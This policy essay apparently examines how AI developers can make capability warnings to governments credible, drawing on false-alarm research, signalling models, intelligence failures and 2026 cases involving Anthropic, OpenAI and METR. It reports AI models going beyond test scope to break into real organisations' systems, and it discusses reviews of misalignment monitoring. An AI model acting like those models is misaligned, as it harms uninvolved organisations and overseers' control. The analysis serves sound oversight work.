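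Stating probabilities helps because officials then know in advance that some warnings will be false alarms. If a developer issues ten warnings that each give a 30% chance of danger, about seven should turn out to be false alarms. An official who knew the probabilities would have no reason to lose faith after the seventh, but one who was told only "act now" each time would count seven mistakes. A single warning is harder to prove wrong when it gives a probability, so the official should keep a record and check whether the 30% warnings come true about 30% of the time.

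### The colour-coded terror alerts

Warnings can lose their force even when they are not false. In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the US government introduced a five-colour scale for the threat of terrorism, running from green (low) through blue, yellow and orange to red (severe). The level moved between yellow and orange and never fell to green or blue. Officials used red only once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain after British police uncovered a plot to bomb airliners. After that month, the level stayed at yellow for the country and orange for air travel for more than four years, until the government abolished the scale in 2011.

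Some alerts were specific, such as one in 2004 for financial institutions in New York, New Jersey and Washington. But most gave the public no place, method of attack or end date, and little advice beyond staying vigilant, so a traveller who heard that the level was orange had nothing to do differently.

An alert level that stays orange every day, whether or not there is an attack, also gives people no information about that day's danger. No one could show that the alert was false, either, because a month without an attack was compatible with both a real threat and an imaginary one. The scale's history doesn't prove that the alerts caused fatigue, because public fear of terrorism would probably have faded anyway as the attacks receded into the past.

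In April 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced its colour-coded threat levels with the National Terrorism Advisory System. Its alerts describe the threat, advise people what to do, and expire on a stated date unless the department renews them. The department issued no alerts in the system's first four years. In December 2015 it added bulletins, a milder kind of notice for general trends, and from early 2021 to late 2023 it issued one after another about a heightened threat. Officials have to reconsider a warning when it is due to expire, but they can renew it indefinitely.

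An AI developer could repeat this mistake by labelling every new model "high risk" for hacking. Officials would learn more if the developer told them what had changed since the last model and which precautions were no longer enough.

### GPT-2 and the stock of attention

The AI industry's best-known possible false alarm concerned GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger and larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it had still seen no strong evidence of misuse. Much better text generators followed, and GPT-2 came to look harmless. When Anthropic withheld Mythos seven years later, sceptics cited GPT-2 as proof that AI companies advertise their products by calling them dangerous. The comparison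 was more tempting because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his co-founder Jack Clark had worked at OpenAI in 2019.

GPT-2 is a weaker precedent than it looks. OpenAI said that the model might be misused and presented its decision partly as an experiment in responsible release. It was right that GPT-2 could write plausible text, but the harm did not appear. In 2026 Anthropic could point to repaired flaws in widely used software, and the British government's testers published their own results. Someone who distrusts Anthropic because of GPT-2 can still check that evidence.

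The GPT-2 case does support a more general worry. Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously argue that the public has limited patience for a developer's warnings, and that each alarming announcement reduces it, especially if the claim is poorly supported or also helps the company raise money. They argue that if a developer exhausts that patience with warnings about minor dangers, none will be left for a major one.

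The argument confuses a developer's credibility with officials' time. A developer can rebuild credibility, because a warning that proves correct should make people more willing to believe the next one, but even a correct warning takes up officials' time. If a government office can properly examine three warnings a month and receives ten, it will read seven superficially, however honest the senders are. The tornado research suggests that frequent warnings needn't destroy public response, but a household can act on a siren in minutes, whereas an office may need weeks to assess a model. Saving officials' time is therefore a better reason for limiting warnings than protecting the company's reputation.

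### When a warning prevents the danger

A warning that prevents harm can look like a false alarm. Before January 1, 2000, governments and companies spent heavily to correct software that stored years as two digits and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Few serious failures followed, and many people concluded that the danger had been invented. Programmers replied that failures were rare because they had fixed the software. The sceptics' stronger evidence was that some countries that had prepared much less also had few serious problems. The most likely explanation is that the flaw was real and some of the spending was unnecessary.

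Counting an averted danger as a false alarm can make an official trust the sender much less than they should. Suppose an official thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful, with 80% of its warnings right, or careless, with 20% right. The next warning then has a 50% chance of being right. After one false alarm, the probability that the developer is careful falls to 20%, and the chance that its next warning is right falls to 32%. That is reasonable if the first warning was false. But if the danger was real and the warning helped avert it, the chance should have risen to 68%, more than twice the official's estimate.

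Anthropic could face this problem over Mythos. Mozilla has fixed the flaws the model found in Firefox, so attackers can no longer use them against anyone who has installed the update. If there is no large increase in attacks, some people will say there was never anything to fear.

A developer whose warning was wrong can also claim that the warning averted a disaster. Officials can test that claim with evidence other than the absence of a disaster. They can keep a copy of the unrepaired software and check whether the model can break into it. They can also look at organisations that ignored the warning. If those organisations suffered no more attacks than the ones that took precautions, the precautions probably did less than the developer claims.

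### Do trained officials react like the public?

Most of this evidence comes from householders and students, whereas capability warnings go to people whose job is to assess threats. However, training does not seem to remove the false alarm effect. LeClerc's review covers experiments in which people responded more slowly to less reliable alarms, including one with maritime students who used an automated system to identify disturbances.

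Officials differ from residents warned about tornadoes in ways that could weaken or strengthen the effect of false alarms. An official usually has days rather than minutes to respond and can ask CAISI to repeat a developer's test, so the developer's record matters less. But an official is more likely than a resident to find out that a warning was wrong. Preparing for a false alarm can also cost a government millions of dollars, and the official who recommended the preparations may have to explain the spending to a minister. That official may demand more evidence next time than a family that spent 20 minutes sheltering.

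Staff turnover adds to the problem, because a new official may hear that a company once exaggerated but not what the company said or how sure it was. Breznitz's effect probably applies to officials too, but the tornado figures are a poor guide to its size. To measure it, researchers would have to give working officials a series of realistic AI warnings, vary how many proved false, and record how the officials responded to the next one.

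## How can a company with money at stake make its warning credible?

Even a developer that has never raised a false alarm may profit if an official believes its warning. When a developer calls its model dangerous, it also signals to investors that the model is powerful, and Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public by late October 2026, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A warning can also lead to rules that cost rivals more than they cost the developer. But the developer loses money if the government delays its launch, so it has reasons both to exaggerate a danger and to understate it.

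### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends the rules to serve itself rather than the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A month later Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to Anthropic's report that Chinese state hackers had used Claude Code by accusing people of using dubious studies to frighten politicians into regulating open models out of existence. Meta released open models, so it had an interest in the matter too.

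Critics who say a company's warnings serve its own interests are most persuasive when they don't accuse anyone of lying. Suppose a law makes every developer of advanced models spend $20 million a year on tests and reports. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion and 20% for one with sales of $100 million. Executives at the larger company who sincerely fear AI will find such a law easy to support. Their experts will probably also advise on the tests, so the law may end up requiring what the company already does. An official could confirm every fact in the company's warnings and still help it shut out competitors.

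Some critics who want stricter rules are also suspicious. Mowshowitz reproduces AI-safety advocate Nathan Calvin's list of complaints about Anthropic's conduct. One is about a draft bill the company shared with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Calvin thought the bill would also have made it very hard for the executive branch to block an AI company's systems.

Amodei answered Calvin by listing things Anthropic had done for safety at a commercial cost. It had supported SB 53, California's AI transparency law, when regulation was unpopular, and it had delayed Mythos, refused to sell to companies based in China and clashed with the Pentagon. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it would be a poor way to hold back start-ups. Mowshowitz did not think any of these decisions was a scheme, but he suspected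 that other considerations had left Anthropic little choice in several cases.

The reply is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush small companies, but a weaker answer to the claim that it wants rules written around its own practices. A warning can be accurate even if either claim is true, because a company can lobby for favourable rules and also have a model that can break into a water utility. Officials should therefore assess the capability separately from the proposed remedy, and check the warning more carefully the more they doubt the company's motives.

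### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and the recipient cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, shows how much such a message can convey when the sender and recipient want different things. In a version of its standard example, a developer knows how severe a danger is on a scale from 0 to 100, where every value is equally likely. A government official wants a response exactly as strong as the danger, but knows that the developer wants one 10 points stronger.

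Exact figures are useless here. If the official took them at face value, the developer would add 10 to each, the official would learn to subtract 10, and the developer would then add 20. But a vaguer message can survive. Suppose the developer says only "below 30" or "above 30", and the official responds with the middle of the range, 15 or 65:

- If the danger is 20, the developer would like a response of 30. Since 15 is closer to that than 65 is, it has no reason to lie.
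- If the danger is 40, the developer would like 50, which is closer to 65, so it again tells the truth.
- If the danger is exactly 30, the developer would like 40, which is equally far from both responses.

The developer could credibly distinguish up to five levels of danger if its bias were only 2 points, but the official would learn nothing if the bias were 25 points or more. With a moderate conflict of interest, the official can still learn something from a warning, but may be able to safely conclude only that the situation is serious. Real officials have a harder task than the one in the example because they do not know the size or even the direction of the bias. A company might want a strong response one month and a quiet launch the next.

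A developer can make its warning more credible with a costly signal, an action that would lose money for a company that knew its claim was false. Suppose that postponing a release costs $300 million in lost sales. If the model is dangerous, the delay also saves the company an expected $250 million in lawsuits and lost customers, so the net cost is $50 million. If the model is harmless, the company loses the full $300 million. Now suppose the company gains $100 million if officials believe its warning. The delay is then worthwhile only if the model is dangerous, so it is good evidence. But if being believed is worth $400 million, perhaps because the company is about to sell shares, the delay is profitable either way and isn't evidence of danger. Officials therefore have to compare the cost of the signal with what the company could gain by bluffing.

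*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts older models of military signalling to states competing over powerful AI. It describes four kinds of costly signal, which also apply loosely to companies. A developer sinks a cost when it spends money it cannot recover, such as a donation to people who repair open-source software. It ties its hands when it makes a promise that would be expensive to break. It pays in instalments when the cost keeps growing, as lost sales do during a delay. A reducible cost is one the developer can partly recover if its claim is true, such as the cost of building safeguards that only a dangerous model needs.

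Tying hands works only if the commitment lasts. Calvin's list includes the third version of Anthropic's safety policy, which dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He may be right, but an official will give less weight to the company's next promise if the company can rewrite it.

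### Two labs that don't trust each other

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* applies this kind of reasoning to two competing AI labs. Each lab has early warning tests whose results the other cannot see. Each decides whether to take on a costly safety project and whether to share its evidence with its rival.

The first result is a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay as it was after conditions have changed. Each lab fears losing its position in the race, so it sets its risk threshold for acting so high that even a compelling warning would not meet it.

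Some invented figures show how this can happen. A catastrophe would cost each lab 100. A safety project costs 10 and removes half of the original risk, so two projects remove all of it. A lab that runs a project while its rival does not also loses 30 in market position, which the rival gains. If both labs act, both are better off whenever the probability of catastrophe is above 10%. But a lab that acts alone loses 40 in total to remove half the risk, which is worthwhile only above 80%. At 50%, neither lab acts, even if both believe the warning and want both to act. Better evidence would not help much, because the potential loss of market position is what stops them. A government could help by requiring both to act, so that neither lost market position to the other.

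The second result is that a lab can undermine trust in whatever the labs share if it discloses evidence selectively to make a warning sound more severe. Suppose a test wrongly flags harmless models 10% of the time. A lab that runs 20 such independent tests on a harmless model has an 88% chance of at least one alarm. If it shows its rival that alarm and withholds the other 19 results, the rival learns almost nothing. A rival that cannot tell whether a lab ran one test or 20 also has to discount honest warnings. Schneier and Lie had the same worry about the "highlight reel" for Mythos. A developer can reduce the problem by giving officials a list of its tests in advance and then reporting every result.

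The study concludes that a warning is most credible when the recipient is close to verifying the evidence for itself. A bluff is riskier when the recipient will soon discover it. The study also examines how easily labs could game existing early warning systems, and proposes a simple way to score warnings about scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals of its own.

Neither player in this model is a government. Unlike a rival lab, an official does not lose customers by believing a warning and can compel a company to hand over documents. But governments also have rivals. Axios reported that in September 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent answered calls for a slowdown by saying that the United States could not pause because China would not (*Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). A minister in that position can fully believe a warning and still face the same dilemma as the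 two labs.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which each lab races harder as more labs join. In the model, three racing labs get through a period of very fast AI progress in 18 months, while a common limit on the share of effort they devote to research would stretch it to 69 months. Yet if every lab published its capability findings at once, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead.

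*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that openness can increase risk, because a lagging competitor that learns its rival is close to winning may rush out an unsafe system rather than lose everything. This result probably differs from Gan's because the labs learn different things. Gan's labs can use one another's findings, while the laggard learns only that it is losing. A capability warning is closer to the laggard's case, since a rival would learn from it that another company is ahead but get no help catching up. That is a reason to warn the government privately first. However, all three models are theoretical, and their results depend on assumptions that nobody has checked against the behaviour of real labs.

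### Letting others run the tests

A developer can help a government come close to verifying its warning by giving it the model. UK AISI's results for Mythos Preview were better evidence than Anthropic's own announcement, partly because they included the model's failures. Officials with direct access can also find things that the developer never mentioned. On August 4, 2026, UK AISI published a report on its tests of a later model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 attempts at a hacking exercise, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. Testers' confirmation of a company's other claims is more credible when they are willing to publish results that embarrass it.

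That episode also shows a risk of handing over the model. UK AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, which was its standard practice at the time, and the model was running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models. The institute has since changed that practice. A government also sees only the version it receives, on the date the company chooses, and cannot tell from the model alone how long the company's staff have been using it.

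Private evaluators can also repeat a developer's tests, but this adds little if both sets of tests share the same flaws. An evaluator can also form its own opinions while still relying on the developer's data. In September METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 for its ability to do AI research. METR took no payment and ran a few tests of its own, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could also review and edit the text before METR approved it. The assessment is a useful second opinion on Anthropic's evidence, but it falls well short of an independent replication. An official should ask who ran the tests, who paid the evaluator, and who could change the wording.

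### Publishing results that cut the other way

People tend to believe a statement more readily if it harms the speaker. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company had disclosed three of them in July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it discovered that the search had missed some, which contained the fourth case. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

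Whether such an admission goes against a company's interest depends on what the reader suspects. Admitting four break-ins looks damaging to a reader who thinks Anthropic hides dangers, but it looks like advertising to one who thinks the company promotes itself by frightening people. Admitting the failed search is embarrassing on either view, so it is better evidence of candour than admitting the break-ins.

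A developer that wants officials to believe a capability warning should publish any results that make the model look less impressive, since a company trying to exaggerate the danger would leave them out. These include the model's failed attempts, its false reports of flaws, and the tasks on which an older model did equally well.

A company that is candid in one document may not be candid in the next. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic also wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, and later backed away from the letter. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better.

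### The six-week delay of November 2026

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic was postponing its latest model by six weeks. He wrote that without stronger safeguards, criminals were more likely to misuse the model, and the model was more likely to take unauthorised actions such as hacking. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company had also limited its own employees' use of the model and might wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

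The pause costs Anthropic more than a blog post would, but outsiders do not know how much. If the recent trend continues, the length of task that leading models can complete will grow by about 30% in six weeks, so a rival could close a small gap in that time. But Anthropic can keep selling its existing models, and some customers will buy the new one later. Johnson also reported that Amodei meant the pause to nudge other companies towards calling for a larger halt. A company with that aim might delay a model even if the model was not unusually dangerous.

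The limit on internal use is probably the better signal. It slows Anthropic's research, and it is less useful as advertising because customers never see it. But officials also cannot see whether the company keeps to it. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, access similar to an employee's. If these evaluators could publicly confirm how staff were using the model, officials would not have to rely on Amodei's word.

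Even a very expensive delay would be evidence only that Anthropic did not think its safeguards were ready for this model. Governments could learn little from it about whether other companies' models are as dangerous, or whether Congress should adopt the pauses in training that Amodei recommended in the same essay.

### What METR found when it looked inside

METR reviewed Anthropic's claims about risk several times in 2026, with increasing access. In May, METR (2026) examined the company's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since February, and it thought Anthropic's own evidence was inadequate. The company had relied on a staff survey with too few people and vague questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

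In October METR turned to misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its makers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also came to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

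The November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research went much deeper. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on it, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that capabilities were improving at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. On a composite of many benchmarks, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

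Readers cannot resolve this uncertainty for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

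METR was also candid about its own position. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

On the same day, METR published a second review, which compared Anthropic's public August report with what the company had written privately. The public report put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". It also cautioned that the company's most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure further progress (Benzinga, 2026). In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the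 true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that describing it as roughly two would have been more informative than describing it as less than two.

A figure of 1.97 is less than two, so the public statement was not exactly false, but two was the number that mattered under Anthropic's safety policy. The company crosses a threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest earlier rate and can plausibly attribute this to AI (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed it, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold,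 and on November 10 it announced that it had met it, based on what it expected from future models.

Anthropic gave the public a milder account than its private one, on a question where a higher answer would have put the company over its own threshold. This counts against the view that Anthropic always exaggerates. An official who discounted every Anthropic warning to allow for hype would have made the error worse.

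Outsiders still disagree about how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR's tentative figure was about 80%. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) put it below half, using a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If AI makes researchers twice as productive and the company also doubles its computing power for experiments, progress doubles, but the extra productivity alone would raise it by only 46%. Someone with access to the redacted data could probably narrow the disagreement.

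Commercial secrecy is a good reason to hide such details from OpenAI, but a weaker one to hide them from CAISI, which sells no models. Mowshowitz supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows. A developer would gain more credibility by offering the full version before anyone demanded it. Doing so would carry some risk, because officials can leak documents and may later work for a competitor.

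### Iraq in 2002 and Ukraine in 2022

Officials also judge a warning by the sender's earlier ones, and a bad one can damage the sender's credibility for decades. In October 2002, after less than three weeks' work, American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion in 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

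The agencies' initial suspicion was reasonable, because Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and had concealed much of its weapons work from inspectors. But after UN inspectors left in 1998, analysts increasingly filled gaps in their evidence with assumptions. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came mainly from one defector in Germany, code-named Curveball. He had made it up, and American intelligence officers had not been able to question him properly. Specialists at the Energy Department doubted that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, and State Department analysts did not accept that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

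Those dissents appeared in the secret estimate, but the public version left out most of the caveats and did not reveal which agencies disagreed, much as a lab might show a rival only its most alarming test. Outsiders had one way to check the claims, through UN inspectors, who returned in November 2002, carried out hundreds of inspections and found no banned stockpiles. American leaders took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding them well.

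In the autumn of 2021, American agencies concluded that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, and in November they briefed the NATO allies. Britain agreed, but many French and German officials doubted that President Vladimir Putin would invade. The head of France's armed forces later explained that French analysts had thought the conquest would cost Russia too much. They were right about the cost but wrongly assumed it would deter Putin, which is the mirror-imaging error that Heuer described.

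Faulty US intelligence about Iraq's weapons made such doubts easier to defend. On February 3, 2022, a State Department spokesman announced that Russia planned to fake an attack as a pretext for war. A reporter asked for evidence and reminded him that the weapons in Iraq were never found. Two weeks later, a week before Russia invaded, Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the UN Security Council that he knew people doubted the warning because earlier intelligence had proved wrong.

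The memory of Iraq cannot explain all the disbelief, because Britain had made the same mistake in 2002 and still believed the warning in 2021. Britain shares far more raw intelligence with the United States than France or Germany does, and its own agencies had reached similar conclusions. This fits the race model, in which the recipients who believe a warning are those who can nearly verify it.

To persuade everyone else, the American and British governments released much more intelligence than usual. In December American officials gave reporters satellite photographs and an estimate that Russia might use 175,000 troops. In January Britain named a politician it believed Moscow wanted to install in Kyiv. Private satellite companies published their own pictures, which let anyone check the build-up but not whether Putin intended to invade.

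The releases did not prevent the war. They probably made Russia's excuses less convincing and helped the allies agree on sanctions within days, although the invasion itself would have united them somewhat. Nobody can tell whether Russia abandoned a staged attack because the Americans had exposed it.

The intelligence agencies that correctly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine also wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days. Similarly, a developer that is right about what its model can do may still be wrong about who will use it and how much damage they will cause.

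## How early should a developer warn?

A developer that waits for conclusive tests will be easier to believe, but its warning may come too late for anyone to use. OpenAI faced this choice in August 2026 over Astra, a model it was still developing. On August 7 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety policy. It had come to that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It confirmed the finding on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), and released the model two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

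On that timetable, waiting for confirmation would have cut the public's notice from 27 days to two. In its August announcement, OpenAI said it would work with government agencies to test the model, but did not say whether it had told any government before the announcement.

The evidence was much better by September. Astra had scored 100% on an existing test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen the answers during training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, and Astra did far better on it than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In assessments led by human experts, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

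### Five possible moments

A developer can warn a government at any of five moments, and it can send an early, tentative warning and then update it.

| Moment | What the developer knows | What a government can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast before training | Past trends, results from smaller models, planned computing power | Hire staff, pay for repairs, design tests |
| Tests during training | Scores from an unfinished model | Ask for tighter security, prepare to test the finished model |
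| First internal use | How the model performs on real work | Test the model, privately warn operators of exposed systems |
| Before release | Fuller test results, and how well the safeguards work | Help defenders get early access, seek a delay or limits on use |
| After release | What customers and some attackers do with it | Speed up repairs, help victims, seek restrictions on access |

A forecast made before a model is trained is a strategic warning. The developer can base it on private information, such as how much computing power it plans to use and how its smaller models performed. The forecast will often be wrong about dates, so it is best suited to measures that would be worthwhile anyway, such as training security staff.

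Tests during training provide more specific evidence, but a low score is only weakly reassuring because the model may improve with more training or better tools. A model can also cause harm at this stage. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face during testing was a research prototype that the company never meant to release, according to a July statement by OpenAI (2026). A rule requiring warnings only before release would not have covered that prototype.

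Just before release, the developer can still decide who gets the model first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to analyse how much this choice matters. In the game, a defender has to find a software flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and build an attack, or work backwards from the patch once it ships. The attacker still has fewer steps if both sides get a new model at the same time or if neither gets it, and the defender does best when it gets the model first.

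That result depends on attackers staying a generation behind during the defender's head start. They won't if a rival releases a similar model or someone steals the first one. Landolt and colleagues also estimated each model's abilities using a panel of language models, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than any particular length of head start.

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can still restrict it after release, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A warning about an open-weight model is therefore useful only if it comes before release.

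### How strong should the evidence be?

A simple formula from decision theory gives how strong the evidence needs to be to justify a warning. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous before the latest evidence arrives. Let F be the harm from a false alarm and M the harm from a miss. Let L be the likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely the evidence is if the model is dangerous than if it is harmless.

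1. Silence costs M if the model is dangerous, and a warning costs F if it is harmless. The developer should therefore warn when the probability of danger times M is greater than the probability of no danger times F.
2. Dividing both sides by the probability of no danger and by M gives the same rule in odds: warn when the odds of danger are greater than F/M.
3. The odds of danger after the evidence are L × p/(1 − p).
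4. The developer should therefore warn when L > (1 − p)/p × F/M.

A developer should compare how likely the evidence would be if the danger were real with how likely it would be if there were no danger. It should warn when the ratio of the first to the second is greater than the prior odds against danger, multiplied by the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of failing to warn about a real danger.

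Suppose the prior probability of danger is 10%, so the odds against it are 9 to 1, and a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. The threshold is then 9 × 1/20 = 0.45. This is below 1, so the developer should warn even on some evidence that points away from danger, such as a test result that is twice as likely to come from a harmless model as from a dangerous one. Because a miss is so much worse than a false alarm, the developer should stay silent only if the evidence lowers the probability of danger from 10% to below about 4.8%.

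A clean result from a weak test is not a good enough reason to stay silent. If a test flags 40% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones, a dangerous model passes 60% of the time and a harmless one 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a pass is therefore 0.63, which is still above the 0.45 threshold for staying silent. If the test instead flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, the ratio falls to 0.11 and the developer can stay silent after a pass.

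If lost credibility makes a false alarm four times as harmful, the threshold rises to 9 × 4/20 = 1.8, so a dangerous model must be nearly twice as likely as a harmless one to produce the result. The developer should then warn only when the probability of danger is above about 17%, so a 10% suspicion without further evidence is not enough.

All of these inputs are partly guesses:

- **The prior.** Nobody has a long record of which models turned out to be dangerous. If the prior is 2% instead of 10%, the two thresholds rise to 2.45 and 9.8. An alarm from the better test has a ratio of nine, so it would meet the first and narrowly miss the second.
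- **The cost of a miss.** A developer's tests can't measure this, and it should include only the harm that a warning could prevent. If a late warning could prevent just a fifth of the harm, the threshold in the first example rises from 0.45 to 2.25.
- **The cost of a false alarm.** Officials' time and a delayed launch are fairly easy to price. The fourfold increase for lost credibility is invented, and the research on tornado warnings and laboratory games does not supply a better number for officials.
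- **The likelihood ratio.** To calculate it, testers need to know how often their test flags dangerous and harmless models, and they seldom do.

The formula still helps identify what people disagree about. Two executives arguing about whether to call CAISI may agree about the test but disagree about how bad a mistake would be.

It also shows why a company's own threshold will probably be too high, because most of the victims of a missed danger would be outside the company. In the example with costly false alarms, suppose the company bears the whole cost of a false alarm but only a tenth of the harm from a miss. Its threshold is then 18 instead of 1.8, and even an honest company will stay silent about evidence that should have gone to the government.

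A developer can also wait for a better test. As before, count a false alarm as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 20. With a 10% prior, warning immediately is worth 1.1 units on average (0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1). Waiting for the better test, and warning only if it raises an alarm, is worth 1.71 units if the delay does no harm. Waiting is therefore better unless the delay reduces the harm a warning can prevent by more than about a third. A month of testing could easily cause that large a reduction if defenders need three months to prepare and the release is three months away. Sending a tentative warning and updating it later avoids much of this problem, as long as officials don't treat the first message as a demand for emergency action.

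### What changes in 30 or 90 days?

Review periods of 30 and 90 days appear in both company policies and law. If the length of task that leading models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of about 1.2 in 30 days and 1.8 in 90. For example, it would rise from 20 hours to about 24 hours after 30 days and 35 hours after 90.

This growth is in the best models available at any given time. A single model doesn't improve while its developer reviews it, although people may find better ways of using it. A long review therefore mainly increases the chance that other companies will reach the same capability before the government hears about it. Progress also comes in steps, as developers finish new models, so a given month might bring no change or a doubling.

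A 1.8-fold increase in task length also doesn't make a model 1.8 times as dangerous. A small increase might let a model finish an attack as long as UK AISI's 20-hour simulation, while a much larger one might add little danger if attackers already get what they want from shorter tasks. The harm also depends on the developer's safeguards and on how quickly defenders repair their systems. METR's trend is an even worse guide for skills far from software, such as laboratory biology.

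### The thresholds developers use now

Several developers have already published capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require extra precautions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

A model reaches Critical for hacking if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. That is a very high bar for a first warning. A model that could break into most small hospitals but few well-defended systems might not meet it.

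OpenAI has no single fixed testing interval that would determine when it learns of a capability jump. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a growing set of automated tests that can keep up with frequent model improvements, along with slower examinations by experts. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the policy contained almost nothing about the tests themselves.

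The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one the automation of research. None is specifically about hacking, the subject of Anthropic's best-known warning, so a developer can't rely on its list of thresholds to identify everything a government should hear about.

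Anthropic can treat the research threshold as crossed based on what it expects, which allows an earlier warning but relies more on the company's judgement.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed. The 30 days start when Anthropic reaches that conclusion, so a slow investigation delays the deadline.

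Testing more often can make each test less thorough. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reported finishing one round of tests in 2024 three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, because rushed testers do a worse job of drawing out a model's abilities. Its earlier policy had also called for a safety margin, so that tests would give notice before a model became dangerous, but the company admitted that it could not confidently predict such a margin with its methods. By February 2026, the company found it harder to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold for automated research, and its assessments had become more subjective than it liked.

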